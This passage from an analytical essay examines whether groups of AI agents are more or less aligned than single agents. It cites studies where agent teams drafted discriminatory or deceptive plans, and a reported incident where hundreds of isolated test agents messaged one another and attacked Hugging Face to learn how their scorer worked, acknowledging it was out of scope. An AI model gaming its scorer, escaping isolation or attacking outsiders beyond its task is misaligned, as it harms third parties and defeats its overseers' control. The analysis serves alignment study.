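But being affected can't be enough. The company's success affects a competitor, who would like it to fail, but nobody thinks the company is supposed to serve its competitor. Customers have a better claim because they pay the company for something it has promised them. The company can also be a principal. A clerk who secretly refunds wrong charges is aligned with the customers but misaligned with the company.

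### Groups of language models

Whether a group behaves better or worse than its members depends partly on how they divide the work. Suppose three AI systems each make the right decision 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they all judge the same question and the majority decides, the group is right about 97% of the time. If each handles a different part of a job and all three parts have to be right, the group succeeds only about 73% of the time. Voting helps less when the systems are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the majority would be right only 90% of the time.

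*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model working alone with a team of agents that all ran on the same model. In ten tasks based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. In one, the client wanted a regional bank to make more profit, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. In two further tasks, a team wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

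Shen and colleagues define misalignment by behaviour. They mainly used a language model to grade how well each proposal fitted principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For the software, they measured the share of false articles and of missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved more for the business but were less ethical. On a seven-point scale for ethics, the model's proposals scored 2.92 points higher when it worked alone. Some of this gap came from refusals, which got perfect ethics scores, but a gap of 2.27 remained among the proposals that did what the client asked. Human raters who didn't know which system wrote each proposal also rated the single agent's higher, at an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'. The human and automated scores correlated only moderately (0.57), so the direction of the difference is more certain than its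 size.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents given one, such as a financial projection, tended to ignore ethical concerns that weren't in their instructions. Agents with a broader view raised concerns, but their colleagues often ignored these agents and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent devised a way to promote false stories, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself.

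The first cause is similar to a scaffold that drops an engineer's warning. An agent that prepares a financial projection may be willing to respect a limit that nobody has told it about. The agents that stopped writing to colleagues who objected are harder to excuse, so these teams don't seem to be pure cases of aligned members in a misaligned group.

Small losses can also add up as one agent delegates to another. Suppose a client ranks ten outcomes, which gives 45 pairs, and each agent in a chain reverses three of the pairs in the ranking it receives. Each agent's match with the one before it is (42 − 3)/45, or about 0.87. After five handovers, up to 15 pairs may be reversed, and the last agent's match with the client could be as low as (30 − 15)/45, or about 0.33. Some reversals might cancel out, but there is no guarantee that they will.

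Newer models can do better. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in ethics scores between the single agent and the team changed as follows.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better both alone and in a team, and the gap between the two conditions stayed the same. The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1, for instance, got low ethics scores in both conditions. Models therefore don't always behave worse in teams, but a model that behaves well alone won't necessarily behave well in a team.

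When the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks closed, the teams' advantage on business goals also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests the Opus 4.1 teams scored higher on business goals largely because they made proposals a single agent wouldn't make. Their higher scores are therefore poor evidence that a team was more of an agent than a single model.

Shen and colleagues found some evidence that adding more well-behaved members can improve a group's behaviour. Across 90 differently organised consultancies, ethics scores rose with the share of agents given harmless instructions rather than instructions to ignore ethics. How a consultancy was organised made little difference.

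*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports 150 simulations of ten-agent groups that varied how many members had instructions meant to align them. Adding such members reduced an index of harmful group behaviour by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by about 0.8 in Japanese. In a later test with three families of models, the improvement in English held generally, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. Fukui devised the index, and the statistical evidence for the Japanese result is fairly weak, so the finding is more a reason to test groups in several languages than to expect harm. Fukui also cites a 2025 study by Ashery and others in which groups of language-model agents developed biases that the agents didn't show individually.

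### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. The company meant to keep them isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

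Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They had already worked out answers it would have accepted, but wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained them.

We could judge the whole swarm, each agent, or the model that most of them shared. The swarm had some features of a group agent, such as keeping shared records and dividing up its work. One organiser sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to this organiser, which had the same task and more time left, so the swarm's projects could outlast the agents that began them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information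 for the others.

On the other hand, the swarm resembled List's striking workers, because an agent with an impossible task had its own reason to want a way around the scorer. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group (an agent could have several reasons). Coordination was also unreliable. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. The attack faded after many agents, including its main organisers, stopped running at the same time. A firm can usually replace its directors, although few would survive losing so many staff at once. The swarm seems to be a borderline group agent, more organised than a strike but less stable than a firm.

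The verdict on the individual agents doesn't depend on this. Their instructions were to use one particular flaw in the target software, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to stay out. The agents that joined can't use the group as an excuse, any more than a bookkeeper can excuse embezzlement by saying that her colleagues do it too.

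The agents may have a partial excuse. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations, so an agent might have taken another agent's request as a legitimate instruction. But only 25 of the 100 agents seemed to join because of an assignment or an agreed division of labour.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If hundreds of copies misbehave in the same way, a fault in the model is a more likely explanation than hundreds of separate faults. However, the copies had read the same messages, so the group's influence could explain part of the similarity. For the same reason, the 700 agents that joined the attack don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence about the model.

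A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving copies of the model the same impossible tasks in a sealed test environment and letting only some of the copies use a message board. If the copies without access also attacked outsiders, the fault would lie mainly in the model. The incident provides some evidence, because agents typically found the board while already looking for ways to cheat. The group therefore didn't create the aim of cheating, but it may have turned that aim into an attack on another company. If so, OpenAI needs to both retrain the model and keep its agents apart.

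These conclusions are tentative. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it described. They also didn't examine how training produced the behaviour.

### One automated firm, several verdicts

Some alignment researchers imagine a firm run entirely by AI systems and argue that it could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. An economist might see a law-abiding firm that maximises value for its shareholders, and a decision theorist might see an agent that pursues its stated objective perfectly. Someone who studies cooperation might object that the firm is in a race with its competitors that leaves everyone worse off, and a biologist might notice that a single shock could destroy the firm.

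| Description | Verdict | What the verdict concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Economist's | Aligned | What shareholders want |
| Decision theorist's | Aligned | The written objective |
| Cooperation researcher's | Misaligned | What the public wants |
| Biologist's | "Misaligned" | The firm's ability to survive |

The economist and the cooperation researcher have different principals in mind, so they don't contradict each other. The decision theorist judges the firm against its written objective, which may leave out something the shareholders want. The biologist addresses a different question, how well the firm survives, and a firm that is bad at surviving may still have exactly the aims its shareholders want.

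People who agree on a principal and a standard can still disagree about whether a firm has an aim at all. Suppose the shareholders forbid the firm to sell its customers' data. Its AI systems then sell many small pieces of information, none of which identifies anyone, but a buyer can combine them to identify every customer. If the firm is a single agent, it may be evading the ban, which would make it misaligned with its shareholders. If it is more like a market of separate systems, perhaps nothing in it aims to evade the ban, and the firm as a whole can't be judged aligned or misaligned by its motives.

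The shareholders could test this by stopping one kind of sale. If the systems jointly found another way to sell the same data, even though none of them gained from it individually, that would favour treating the firm as one agent. If both descriptions still predicted its behaviour equally well, the firm would be a borderline agent. The shareholders could stop the sales without settling the question, because under a behavioural definition the firm has failed them either way.
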